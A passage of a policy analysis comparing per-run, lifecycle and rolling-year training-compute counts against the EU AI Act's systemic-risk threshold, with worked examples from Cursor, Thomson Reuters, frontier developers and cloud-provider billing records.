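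In month 14 the developer uses 2.25, and the 2.25 it used in month 2 drops out of the rolling sum. The sum therefore stays at 13.5, even though the update takes A over the threshold on the lifecycle count. The exact match is a coincidence of the invented numbers, but whenever a developer updates a model about a year after pre-training it, the pre-training compute leaving the sum will partly or wholly offset the new compute.

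The sum is exactly 10 in month 16. The presumption in Article 51 applies to compute "greater than" 10^25 (AI Act Service Desk), so a rolling rule with the same wording would stop applying that month. By month 17 the sum is 8. A is still in use and more capable than it was in month 5, when the sum first exceeded the threshold.

### Without the experiments or the abandoned run

If the rolling sum leaves out experiments, it is 9.5 in months 5 and 6 and crosses the threshold in month 7, when it reaches 11. The increase comes from the second pre-training run, which the developer later abandons and which adds nothing to A.

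The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group of leading AI developers. Its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute recommends leaving out discarded versions and branches because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. That is a good reason when the total describes a model, but a weaker one when it describes a company, since a failed run is as good evidence as a successful one that the company can train at that scale.

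Excluding abandoned runs from a rolling sum would also change earlier totals after the fact. In month 7 the developer still expects to finish the run, so the run counts and the sum is over the threshold. When the developer abandons the run at the end of month 8, the sum drops back to 9.5, as if it had never crossed the threshold. Any checks that a cloud provider had started in month 7 would no longer have a basis.

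If the experiments and the abandoned run are both left out, only A's compute remains, and the rolling sum never crosses the threshold. It peaks at 9.5, although A's total is 11.5, because the first two months of pre-training have dropped out of the 12-month window by the time of the update. The sum would have reached 11.5 if the developer had made the same update in month 12 or earlier, whereas the lifecycle total is the same whenever the update happens.

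### More realistic experiments

The 0.25 a month for experiments is probably the least realistic number in the example. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the share of three developers' research compute budgets that went to the pre-training and post-training of released models. The shares were 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai over more recent twelve-month periods. In the invented developer's first year, pre-training and post-training A account for 8 of 15.5, or 52%.

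To bring that share down to MiniMax's 22.6%, the developer would have to use about 35 in the year, including about 1.9 a month on experiments. The rolling sum would then cross the threshold in month 3 and stay above it, because the experiments alone would add up to 23 a year. At OpenAI's share, experiments would use about 5.9 a month, and the sum would cross in month 2. In every version, the lifecycle total would be 9.5 at release and 11.5 after the update.

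These are shares of spending, though. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final training runs, so a dollar of experiments buys fewer operations. If it bought half as many, MiniMax's share would imply about 0.95 a month in the example.

Twelve months at 0.83 a month add up to about 10, so any steady use above that rate keeps the rolling sum over the threshold indefinitely. If the rule counts all computing, that use includes answering users' questions. The fall to 8 in month 17 is therefore more realistic for a smaller developer, or for a cloud customer that finishes a project and leaves, than for a large laboratory, which seldom stops computing.

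### A 30% error in the estimate

With the 30% error that the European Commission accepts, a reported total of 9.5 could mean a true total anywhere from 6.7 to 12.4, so A may already have been over the threshold at release. The estimate of 11.5 after the update could mean anything from about 8 to 15, so A may also never have crossed it. A 30% error can't move the total across the threshold if the estimate is below about 7.7 or above about 14.3.

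The guidelines don't specify what happens when the range includes the threshold. A developer should use its best judgement and record its assumptions and the uncertainty, so one with an honest estimate of 9.5 does not have to report.

The choice of formula can matter as much as the margin. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates, one from the chips and one from the model's size and data, and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommend that developers calculate both and use the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two figures multiplied together. For A, there are two possibilities:

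- If 9.5 is the lower figure, the higher one is about 13.3 and the mean is 11.2. A crosses at release, in month 5.
- If 9.5 is the higher figure, the lower one is about 6.8 and the mean is 8. After the update the mean is only 9.7, so A never crosses.

Erben and colleagues would also leave out most synthetic data. By their definition, A's count is 8 at release and exactly 10 after the update, which doesn't exceed the threshold.

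The same 30% would not put the largest run over the threshold, since that run would reach 7.8 at most. The rolling sum would stay above 10 from month 8 to month 12 even if it were 30% lower. The lifecycle count is the most sensitive only because its totals in this example are so close to the threshold.

### Another firm makes the update

Suppose a second firm licenses A and does the month-14 update itself. The finished model's training still used 11.5, but the original developer's total for A stays at 9.5, and the developer has nothing to notify.

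The second firm becomes the provider of the modified model only if it used more than a third of the original's compute. A had no systemic risk at release, so only the 8 that directly updated its parameters counts, and the limit is about 2.7. The firm used 2, so it isn't a provider, and no one has to report that the model has crossed the threshold. Counting 9.5 instead of 8 wouldn't change this result, but it would for an update of 3, which is more than a third of 8 but less than a third of 9.5.

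The outcome also depends on whether the firm knows A's compute. If it doesn't, it has to use the fallback limit, which is only 0.033 in these units. The update is 60 times that, so the firm becomes a provider. A developer that keeps its compute figures secret can therefore give its customers duties they would not otherwise have.

The update could still count toward A's total. Under the guidelines, whether the original provider or another company has modified a model is assessed case by case, and control over the model's parameters may be an important factor. The guidelines' example is fine-tuning through an online interface. If the second firm sends its training data to the developer, and the developer runs the update on its own chips without handing over the parameters, the Commission could treat the developer as the modifier. A's total would then be 11.5, and the developer would have to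 notify the Commission.

The developer's rolling sum is 2 lower from month 14 on, so it falls below the threshold in month 15 instead of ceasing to exceed it in month 16. The second firm's sum rises by 2, which would attract attention only if the firm was already a large user.

### A threshold of 10^26

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26, because they think the current one covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. That threshold is 100 in the example's units, and the highest figure in the table is 15.5.

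More generally, the threshold decides whether the choice of method matters at all:

| Threshold | Which counts cross it |
|---|---|
| Below 6 | All three |
| From 6 to just under 11.5 | Lifecycle and rolling |
| From 11.5 to just under 15.5 | Rolling only |
| 15.5 or more | None |

The example was built so that a threshold of 10 falls in the second row. Multiplying every figure by ten gives the same pattern at 10^26, for a developer whose largest run is 6×10^25 FLOP. For a model like Llama 3.1 405B, with roughly 3.8×10^25 FLOP of pre-training, all three counts cross 10^25 during the first run, so the choice between them mainly affects how long the duties last. If experiments took the same share of compute as at MiniMax, the rolling sum would reach about 35, and the methods would disagree over a much wider range of thresholds.

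Erben and colleagues also suggest tying the threshold to the largest known training runs, for example by keeping it at a tenth of their compute. They report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If the threshold started at 10 in month 1 and rose fourfold a year, it would be about 16 in month 5 and 45 in month 14. In the table, none of the three counts would cross this moving threshold, and the update that put A over the fixed threshold would leave A at about a quarter of the moving one.

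## Which sum best tracks dangerous capability

The hypothetical developer crossed the EU threshold in month 5, in month 14 or never, depending on the count used. To choose a count, a regulator needs to know whether each one rises as models become more capable in general, whether the added capability is dangerous, and whether the count passes the threshold while there is still time to act.

Pre-training compute goes up with general ability, but it can be a poor guide to the particular abilities that regulators mostly worry about, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a pathogen. A model can gain one of those from a small amount of later training or from compute that another company paid for.

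### Pre-training compute and general ability

The best evidence for any of the counts concerns pre-training. Erben and colleagues rely on Epoch AI's comparison of 231 language models, which plots each model's compute against its log-perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. Across the whole set, there is a clear trend for models that used more compute to predict better.

Predicting text is harmless in itself, so the trend matters to the extent that it carries over to other tasks. Erben and colleagues report that compute correlates weakly with scores averaged over many tests, which is enough to forecast results on existing benchmarks, but that it is an unreliable guide to performance on any one task. Their example is GSM8K, a test of school mathematics on which models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80%. Researchers then fine-tuned a model with only 1.3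 billion parameters on high-quality synthetic data and raised its score from 45% to 68%, using about 2% more compute than its original training had taken. That fine-tuning would raise a lifecycle count by only about 2% and leave a per-run count unchanged.

Frontier models can also rank differently on general and specific capabilities. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's general capabilities index with 166 points, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering, Fable led with 167 to Astra's 164. A regulator worried about hacking would care more about software engineering, so even a perfect measure of general ability would have identified the wrong model as the greater concern.

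Pre-training still matters, because later training works better on a strong base. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested different splits of a fixed compute budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning. With small budgets, using nearly all the compute for pre-training worked best. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. The percentages may not apply to commercial models, which are far larger, but the results fit what Cursor, a company that makes software for programmers, found with a model of 30 billion parameters. Cursor continued the model's pre-training by three different amounts, then gave each version identical reinforcement learning. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the versions that predicted code better before reinforcement learning also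 performed better after it.

Pre-training compute is therefore a reasonable early sign of how capable a model could become. How much of that potential the developer realises depends on the later stages.

### What later training adds

Later training stages used to add little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3 405B took roughly 3.5×10^23 FLOP, or 1% of pre-training. Their estimate uses about 9,000 training steps, a guessed 16,000 examples per step, and an assumed 1,000 tokens per example, which comes to about 2.4×10^15 FLOP per example for a model of that size. The estimate for DeepSeek's R1, less than a year later, was about 20%.

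Figures from 2026 for reinforcement learning's share of training vary widely, partly because they measure different things. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) measures the energy use of one developer's language models, and reports that reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million chip-hours, or 17% of the total excluding data generation. Reinforcement learning's share of FLOP was probably lower, since chips tend to spend more time waiting during it than during pre-training. If the chips ran at half the utilisation of the other stages, 17% of the hours would be about 9% of the operations.

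At the other extreme, Cursor built its coding models, Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, 85% of the newer model's compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning. If the other 15% is Moonshot's original training, Cursor used more than five times as much compute on the model as Moonshot did.

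The table gives the scores of all three models on two public tests of programming, in percent.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 | 69.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 | 79.8 |

Cursor ran these tests itself, and Moonshot reports higher scores for Kimi K2.5 (50.8 and 73.0), so part of the first gain may come from how Cursor set up the tests. The second gain, between the two Composer models, doesn't have that problem. Both models started from the same copy of Kimi K2.5, but Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for the second, among other changes.

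All three models share one pre-training run, so counting only pre-training, as Heim and Koessler recommend, would give them the same figure. A per-run count would give Composer 2.5 a higher figure only if one of Cursor's own runs was larger than Moonshot's. The lifecycle count rises at each step, as the scores do. Better programming tends to help with finding and exploiting software flaws, so these gains are closer to dangerous capability than most benchmark gains are.

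### One FLOP is not worth the same at every stage

Epoch AI objects that a lifecycle count adds together operations that yield very different gains for the same compute. Its main example is OpenAI's o1, which was probably made by giving GPT-4o extra reasoning training. In its high-effort setting, o1 scored 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, and 95% on hard mathematics problems, compared with 50%. Epoch AI guesses that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that the same amount of further pre-training would have changed almost nothing.

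OpenAI hasn't confirmed which model o1 came from or how much compute o1's training took, and some of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer before it answered. DeepSeek's published results are firmer evidence. Its R1-Zero model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning, which used a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes the same move from pre-training to reinforcement learning but is more pessimistic about the gains from that compute. One reason is that each attempt provides little information to learn from. If a model uses a million tokens on a long task and training depends only on whether it succeeded, the attempt provides at most one bit of information, while pre-training on a million tokens corrects a million predictions.

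Both views can be right. The first reinforcement learning on a strong model may bring out abilities that pre-training left unused, while later rounds on longer tasks may need far more compute for each gain. If so, how much a FLOP adds to capability depends on the training stage and on how much of that stage the model has already had.

A regulator could try to correct for this by weighting each stage. If one FLOP of reinforcement learning counted as five, the total for a model with 7×10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 10^24 of reinforcement learning would rise from 8×10^24 to 1.2×10^25 and cross the EU threshold. But nobody knows whether the weight should be five, fifty or a half. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go* (2026) finds that the best use of a fixed post-training budget depends on the model's size, the budget, the reward system and the test. Two developers with equal totals could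 get very different results by using their compute for larger models, more attempts, more updates or better feedback, and any single weight would be wrong for at least one of them.

The plain lifecycle sum therefore probably understates the dangerous capability of models trained with a modest amount of effective reinforcement learning. It still tracks capability better than a count that leaves out reinforcement learning, and developers and regulators can calculate it without first agreeing on how to weight different kinds of compute.

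### The Thomson models

A lifecycle count also has to deal with models whose developer did only a small part of the training. Thomson Reuters, the news and legal information company, provides a well-documented case. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company further trained two open models from the Chinese company Alibaba for legal, tax and news work. The larger resulting model, Thomson-1.0-Large, started from Qwen3.5-397B.

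The team had no more than three dozen engineers and scientists and at most 368 Nvidia B200 chips at any time. The project took three months from the first experiments with Qwen3.5-397B. The final training run for the large model took three weeks and cost under $450,000, about 1% of the total development cost of about $40 million. That total includes staff, experts' pay, partnerships, and reusable research and infrastructure.

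Thomson Reuters estimated the compute for each stage with the European Commission's chip-based formula, using a peak speed of 2.25×10^15 FLOP per second for a B200. The estimates are as follows.

| Stage | Chips | Days | Utilisation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | 128 | 11.8 | 85% | 2.5×10^23 |
| Preference training (two stages) | 64 | 0.7 | 66% | 5.4×10^21 |
| Reinforcement learning, stage 1 | 208 | 2.7 | 35% | 3.8×10^22 |
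| Scoring of answers in stage 1 | 32 | 2.7 | 35% | 5.8×10^21 |
| Reinforcement learning, stage 2 | 224 | 5.7 | 56% | 1.4×10^23 |
| Scoring of answers in stage 2 | 32 | 5.7 | 56% | 2.0×10^22 |
| Total | | | | 4.6×10^23 |

Reinforcement learning and its scoring make up 44% of the total. The utilisation figures come from measurements on the smaller model, and the figure for the first stage of reinforcement learning is uncertain by about half its value. This uncertainty matters little here, because even at full utilisation the total would be only 7.1×10^23 FLOP.

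The per-run count for this model is 2.5×10^23 FLOP, from the continued pre-training. That is a fortieth of the EU threshold.

The lifecycle total for Thomson Reuters' model depends on how much compute Alibaba used to train Qwen3.5, the model it started from. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model is not subject to the EU's systemic-risk duties because their total of 4.6×10^23 FLOP is below the 10^25 threshold. But their table leaves out Qwen3.5's own training, and the Commission's method includes the compute behind parameters that a developer starts from. Qwen3.5-397B uses about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, so by the formula 6 × P × D, Alibaba would have needed about 94 trillion training tokens to bring the total up to the threshold. By the same formula, Llama 3.1 405B used about 16 trillion. Thomson's model is therefore probably under the threshold, though heavy post-training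 or synthetic data at Alibaba could change that. The table also omits the compute used to generate training data, although the team used models to rewrite some of its training text, and the Commission counts such compute when the data is private. Whether Thomson Reuters has a provider's duties depends separately on the one-third rule for modifiers.

The final runs of the large and small models and of two preliminary versions add 6.2×10^23 FLOP to the rolling count. Experiments would add more, but Chen and colleagues don't give a figure for them. The number of chips limits the total. At 50% utilisation, 368 B200s could perform about 3.3×10^24 FLOP in three months and 1.3×10^25 in a year. A company that ran a cluster of this size at that rate all year would pass a rolling threshold of 10^25 FLOP even if no single model came near that level.

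The further training raised the model's average score across 24 test categories from 73.0 to 78.5, one point below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The table shows some of these categories.

| Category | Qwen3.5-397B | Thomson-1.0-Large |
|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 75.3 |
| Legal agent tasks | 70.6 | 85.7 |
| General reasoning | 66.6 | 68.4 |
| Mathematics | 94.9 | 94.0 |
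| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 |

Political neutrality accounts for 1.9 points of the 5.5-point average gain. It is a change in values more than in ability, and without it the average gain is 3.7 points. The gains in legal work and long documents are large for a three-week run, but coding, the category closest to hacking, got worse.

On this evidence, Thomson Reuters produced a much better legal assistant and probably not a more dangerous model, although none of these categories directly tests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. Another company could have spent the same three weeks and $450,000 training the model to attack computer networks, and all three compute counts would have been the same.

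### Whether research compute predicts anything

A rolling sum for a whole developer would include its experiments, which accounted for most of the research compute spending at the three developers Denain and Wu studied. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, while MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai spent $216 million over twelve months.

Denain and Wu assume $2 per chip-hour, 25% utilisation and a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, so a dollar buys roughly 4.5×10^17 FLOP. Experiments use chips less efficiently than that, so the middle column is probably too high.

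| Developer | All research compute | Final runs of released models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.2×10^27 | 2.1×10^26 |
| Z.ai | 9.6×10^25 | 1.2×10^25 |
| MiniMax | 6.3×10^25 | 1.4×10^25 |

The case for counting experiments is that developers use them to find better methods, so a large research compute budget may predict how good the next model will be. Z.ai fits this pattern. In the year to mid-2025, its final training runs totalled only about 1.2×10^25 FLOP, so most or all of its models were probably under the EU threshold, but its rolling sum was almost ten times that threshold. In October 2026, Epoch AI ranked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) on its index of cyber capabilities. A rolling count would have identified Z.ai more than a year earlier.

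But that is one case, chosen with hindsight, and MiniMax had a similar research budget without reaching the same position. With only three developers to compare, Denain and Wu don't draw firm conclusions about what the differences in research spending mean.

A developer's own compute total also leaves out what the developer learns from others. Companies behind the frontier can read published research, study rivals' products or train on their outputs. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. Anthropic's chips generated those answers, so the compute would not appear in MiniMax's total.

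For the largest developers, the rolling sum is nearly useless as a signal of dangerous capability. It can confirm that they are large, which is already known, but it can't identify which of their models need testing. At the rate in the table, OpenAI used 10^26 FLOP about every sixteen days in 2024, so its sum would have been far over the American threshold all year, whatever it was training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's commitment for all compute in 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

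The rolling-year sum is more informative about middle-sized developers, where it may reveal an effort that isn't visible from any single model. The evidence supports using it to decide which of them to question. Counting experiments mostly adds noise when judging a particular model, because two models with the same abilities can have very different amounts of research behind them.

### Hooker's critique and the replies

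Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, made a broader case against compute thresholds in 2024. She argued that compute doesn't determine capability, capability doesn't determine risk, and FLOP is hard to measure consistently. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises her case for policymakers. Cohere trains and sells models, so it has an interest in whether thresholds are adopted.

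Cohere points out that better data, fine-tuning and new designs all improve models without a matching increase in compute. It cites small models that beat larger ones, such as Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperforming Falcon with 180 billion. These examples are weaker evidence than they seem because they compare parameter counts rather than compute, but the general point holds, since newer models do get more capability from the same compute.

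One of Cohere's arguments is out of date. In July 2024 it expected that no existing model would meet the thresholds and that regulators would therefore overlook immediate risks. The concern in Europe is now that the threshold covers too many models.

Erben and colleagues answer Hooker by giving the threshold a narrower purpose, which is to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time. They would review the figure twice a year. Because the Commission can designate models individually, they see no need to lower the threshold for smaller models with dangerous abilities. They also reply that compute can be estimated from the chips whatever the model's design or number format, which removes much of the measurement problem.

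The Commission has to find a smaller model before it can designate it, and finding it takes the kind of testing that a compute threshold is supposed to limit to fewer models. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 would be easy to find because outsiders already test it. A narrow model that a small company trained for hacking and sold privately would be much harder to find.

A threshold meant to find the most advanced models also does not measure danger directly. An ability to attack power stations is as dangerous in 2027 as in 2026, even if by then fifty models have it and none of them is among the most advanced. The threshold can still give regulators warning, because other models tend to gain the same abilities within months. On Epoch AI's cyber index, the best open-weight model matches the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. Epoch AI similarly expects, in *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates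 of 2025*, that abilities appearing at the frontier will be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. Testing the first models to cross a high threshold could therefore give governments and software companies about half a year to prepare.

A compute count is more useful if it crosses the threshold before a dangerous ability appears. The lifecycle count can do that when the developer includes planned post-training in its first estimate, but it does badly when the developer trains continuously. Cursor, for example, says it uses its customers' interactions to train Composer further and releases an improved version several times a day. A dangerous ability might appear weeks before the lifecycle total for such a model crosses a threshold, or might never appear.

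Some evidence supports Hooker's point about risk. Epoch AI polled American adults in June and September 2026, after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. Three months is a short time, and the poll wouldn't pick up attacks on companies or governments. But more capable models don't automatically cause more harm, because harm also depends on who can use them, what safeguards they have and how well the targets defend themselves. No sum of training compute includes these factors.

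### Compute spent when people use a model

None of the three counts properly accounts for compute spent after training, and better tools can improve a finished model with no additional training compute. Epoch AI's examples are OpenAI's o3, which scored much higher with access to tools, and Anthropic's Claude Code, which makes a general model far better at programming by connecting it to the user's files and software.

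Thomson Reuters saw the same effect. It gave its model access to its licensed legal databases and news archive. Experts preferred it to each of five systems from OpenAI and Anthropic that could search the web, in a blind study with more than 3,000 conversations. The advantage was clear on legal questions and mixed on general ones. The databases probably explain much of that difference, and they add nothing to the model's training compute.

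Running a model many times on one problem takes very little compute compared with a training threshold. If a model with 17 billion active parameters attempts a hard problem 1,000 times and writes a million tokens each time, it uses 3.4×10^19 FLOP, assuming two operations per parameter per token. That is less than a ten-thousandth of what Thomson Reuters used to train its large model. If each attempt has a 1 in 500 chance of success and the user can check which ones succeeded, the user will usually find at least one solution. That may be enough for a hacker looking for one working attack.

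Using more compute when a model is used can partly replace training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees with an earlier analysis that, for tasks a model can already solve with enough attempts, spending more on use is frequently cheaper than more reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning can also enable a model to do tasks it could not have done before in any number of attempts. Training compute therefore still affects which tasks a model can do at all, while compute during use affects how reliably it does them.

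Erben and colleagues exclude compute spent using a model, because use happens after the model has left the developer's hands and the threshold applies to developers. They do count techniques such as search when they are part of training, as in AlphaGo Zero. Cursor's daily updates fall between these cases, because answering customers is ordinary use, but the customers' reactions become a training signal for the next version. The compute behind those answers would arguably count under Erben and colleagues' test, which includes training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

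A rolling sum could include use by counting all of a developer's computing. This would add a large and growing amount. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while computing capacity as a whole grew 2.6-fold. But the sum would not distinguish a million people asking for recipes from one person making a million attempts at a cyberattack. An attacker could also run an open-weight model on rented chips or at home, and that compute would not appear in the developer's total.

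## What developers and cloud providers can measure and report

A developer knows what each of its computations was for, so it can work out the size of a single run in advance and can keep a rolling sum up to date with little effort. A cloud provider usually knows little more than how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so it can calculate only the rolling sum without the customer's help.

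### The records a developer needs

To count compute per run, a developer needs the plan and logs for that run. According to Erben and colleagues, once a developer has committed chips to a run, it should have the type and number of chips, the utilisation it expects from small test runs, the shortest and longest likely duration, and a timetable. After the run, the developer can replace these forecasts with measured figures from the logs.

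In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so a separate log for each chip would be unwieldy. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages instead, namely how many chips took part, how busy they were and how long the run lasted. Failures have little effect on the estimate. During the training of Llama 3, a failure every three hours lowered utilisation by only about 1%.

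A lifecycle count needs a ledger that links every job to a model. Model A in the worked example went through pre-training, data generation, post-training and an update nine months after release, and a different team could have done each step. Each entry has to give the job's date and compute, the copy of the model it started from, and what it produced. Without a record of the starting copy, nobody could later tell that the update in month 14 belongs to A.

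Datasets are harder to track than copies of a model. Suppose one team uses 1.5×10^24 FLOP to generate a private dataset for training model A, and another team reuses it a year later to train model B. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the full 1.5×10^24 FLOP presumably counts toward the totals for both models. The second team then needs to know how many samples the first team discarded, which it can't work out from the finished dataset.

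Developers of general-purpose models in the EU must already document the compute, training time and energy they used, although some open-source developers are exempt. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models they released before August 2, 2025 into compliance, but some will have no complete log of every fine-tune and would have to reconstruct the missing compute figures.

For a rolling sum, the developer needs its total chip use by date, but doesn't have to link jobs to models. Its finance and infrastructure staff probably have this total already, because chips and electricity are expensive. The developer has to include both owned and rented chips across all its subsidiaries. If the rule leaves out compute used to answer customers, someone also has to label each job as development or customer use. A company that moves the same chips between the two during the day would need to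 do this hour by hour.

### How accurate a developer's total can be

The Commission allows a 30% margin of error on the overall total, so a developer can estimate small items roughly if it is precise about the large ones. For example, a developer might estimate pre-training at 7×10^24 FLOP, with an error of up to 10%, and private data generation at 2×10^24 FLOP, with an error of up to 100%. The combined error is at most 2.7×10^24 FLOP on a total of 9×10^24, or exactly 30%, so the developer doesn't have to improve the second estimate.

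Reporting the geometric mean of the two estimates, as Erben and colleagues recommend, would help developers stay within the 30% margin. They found that the higher estimate was on average 1.4 times the lower. With that gap, the lower estimate is about 15% below the mean and the higher about 18% above it, while a developer that reported only the lower estimate could be wrong by 40%. Both estimates are within 30% of the mean as long as they differ by less than a factor of about 1.7, but some of the 23 pairs differed by more.

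The choice of average can matter near a threshold. The study's main text recommends the geometric mean, but its annex recommends the harmonic mean, which is twice the product of the two figures divided by their sum and is a little lower. For estimates of 8×10^24 and 1.3×10^25 FLOP, the geometric mean is 1.02×10^25, just over the EU threshold, and the harmonic mean is 9.9×10^24, just under it. A regulator that adopted the proposal would have to specify which mean to use.

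The 20% allowance for untracked small items comes from the same comparison. Erben and colleagues rounded up the 18% gap between an estimate and the mean, reasoning that anything smaller can't be distinguished from measurement error. The developer would only need to certify that the untracked items stay below the limit. The estimate from the chips provides a check because it includes every operation they performed, whatever its purpose. But it would also leave out a fine-tuning job run on a different cluster.

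If the Commission accepted the 20% exclusion alongside its own 30% margin, a developer could leave out a fifth of the compute, underestimate the rest by the full margin, and report 6.2×10^24 FLOP for a model that took 10^25.

A rolling sum has no second estimate to check it against, because the formula based on parameters and tokens needs both counts for every experiment the developer ran in the year. In practice the sum would come from the chips alone, so its accuracy depends on how well the developer measures utilisation.

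### An accounting standard for compute

The Commission lets developers choose how to estimate compute, so two honest companies can reach different totals for similar models. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for a common standard. The paper does not tie them to a particular law or recommend where to set thresholds.

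Casper and colleagues' first principle is to count everything a developer spends on a project, including abandoned branches and the training of a stronger model whose outputs the new one learned from. They argue that a narrow count encourages gaming, and give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out the training of the reasoning model that helped to produce it. Their standard would require developers to record more than the EU's does, and it would need a rule for where a project begins. They accept that it will remain unclear how to count research that contributes to several models.

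Developers could leave out the compute behind resources that anyone can get for free, because the records for such resources are often poor. Regulators might still count the compute behind such a resource if the same developer released it shortly before starting work on the model, for example within the previous six months. That would close the gap that the Commission's rules leave for a developer that publishes its own synthetic data.

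Developers could also leave out compute for work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the count doesn't discourage that work. Erben and colleagues advise against exemptions like this because safety training and capability training are often hard to separate. Casper and colleagues recognise the difficulty and would require a written justification that an auditor can check. The exemption still seems risky because the developer decides how to describe the work. Refusal training also usually uses too little compute to affect whether a model passes a threshold.

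The fourth principle allows estimates when exact figures aren't available. For example, a developer that buys answers from another company's closed model can estimate the compute used to generate them from what it paid and the market price of compute.

Casper and colleagues propose that developers put all this in an itemised report. For each activity in data preparation, pre-training, fine-tuning or testing, developers would describe the purpose, show the calculation, and give the resulting compute and cost. They would also justify every estimate and exemption.

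The other two principles concern the thresholds. Casper and colleagues want separate triggers for cost and compute, either of which would be enough, because a developer can swap one for the other. For example, a developer can pay people to write data instead of using a lot of compute to generate it more cheaply with a model. They also want regulators to revise the standard regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

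They name two drawbacks, the extra work for developers and the danger of sending sensitive information to regulators. The second is serious for a lifecycle count, because a ledger that lists the size and data of every training stage is close to a recipe for the model, and rivals would learn a great deal from a leak. A rolling sum reveals only how much compute a company uses. The Commission has a legal duty to keep such information confidential.

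### What a cloud provider's records show

*Governing Through the Cloud* sorts the information cloud providers might use by whether providers already collect it and whether customers could falsify it. Its findings come from the privacy policies of large and small cloud companies and from conversations with those companies.

| Information | Does the cloud provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
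|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details | Yes | Much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, but the job probably runs slower |
| How busy each chip is | Some do | Partly, but the job probably runs slower |
| Code, data and training settings | No, by design | The cloud provider never sees it |

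Billing records are the most reliable information a cloud provider has, but they don't show what the customer used the computing for, and they leave out any computing the customer did on its own chips or with another cloud company.

Developers and cloud providers can calculate a rolling sum directly from the bills. Suppose a customer used 3 million H100 chip-hours in March 2026, 5 million in September and 2 million in January 2027. On February 1, 2027, its twelve-month total is 10 million chip-hours. At the H100's peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, that is 3.6×10^25 FLOP. By April 1, the March use is more than a year old, and the total falls to 7 million chip-hours, or 2.5×10^25 FLOP.

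Those figures are upper limits for training with 16-bit numbers, because no chip runs at its peak speed all the time. At the usual utilisation of 20% to 60%, the February total is between 7.1×10^24 and 2.1×10^25 FLOP, a range that includes the EU threshold. The total would be lower still if some reserved chips sat idle. Training with 8-bit numbers doubles the limit, so a cloud provider that wants a reliable upper limit has to use the peak speed for the fastest number format the customer might choose.

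A ceiling can rule customers out, because if everything a customer rented, running at peak speed, comes to less than the threshold, no single run on those chips can have passed it. For a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and 16-bit numbers, this rules out anyone who rented less than the equivalent of about 320 H100s for a full year. *Governing Through the Cloud* estimates that a run of 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. At the H100's 16-bit peak speed, those chips would reach about 1.6×10^26, so some 38,000 would be enough. Few customers rent on that scale under either estimate.

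Above the ceiling, the bill is much less informative about any one model. Egan and Heim estimate that total compute during development may be two to four times the compute used for the actual training. A customer who uses 3×10^25 FLOP may therefore have trained a model with between 7.5×10^24 and 1.5×10^25 FLOP. Denain and Wu's figures on research spending suggest the ratio can be much higher at some large developers.

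Cloud providers can learn somewhat more about a workload from how the chips behave. A large pre-training run keeps thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little traffic to the outside. Researchers trained a classifier on such data from more than 3,000 jobs, and it distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. *Governing Through the Cloud* cautions that the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. An error rate of 5% may also be too high when a false alarm goes to a regulator. Reinforcement learning is probably harder to identify, because the model spends much of the time generating attempts, which can look to an outsider like answering users.

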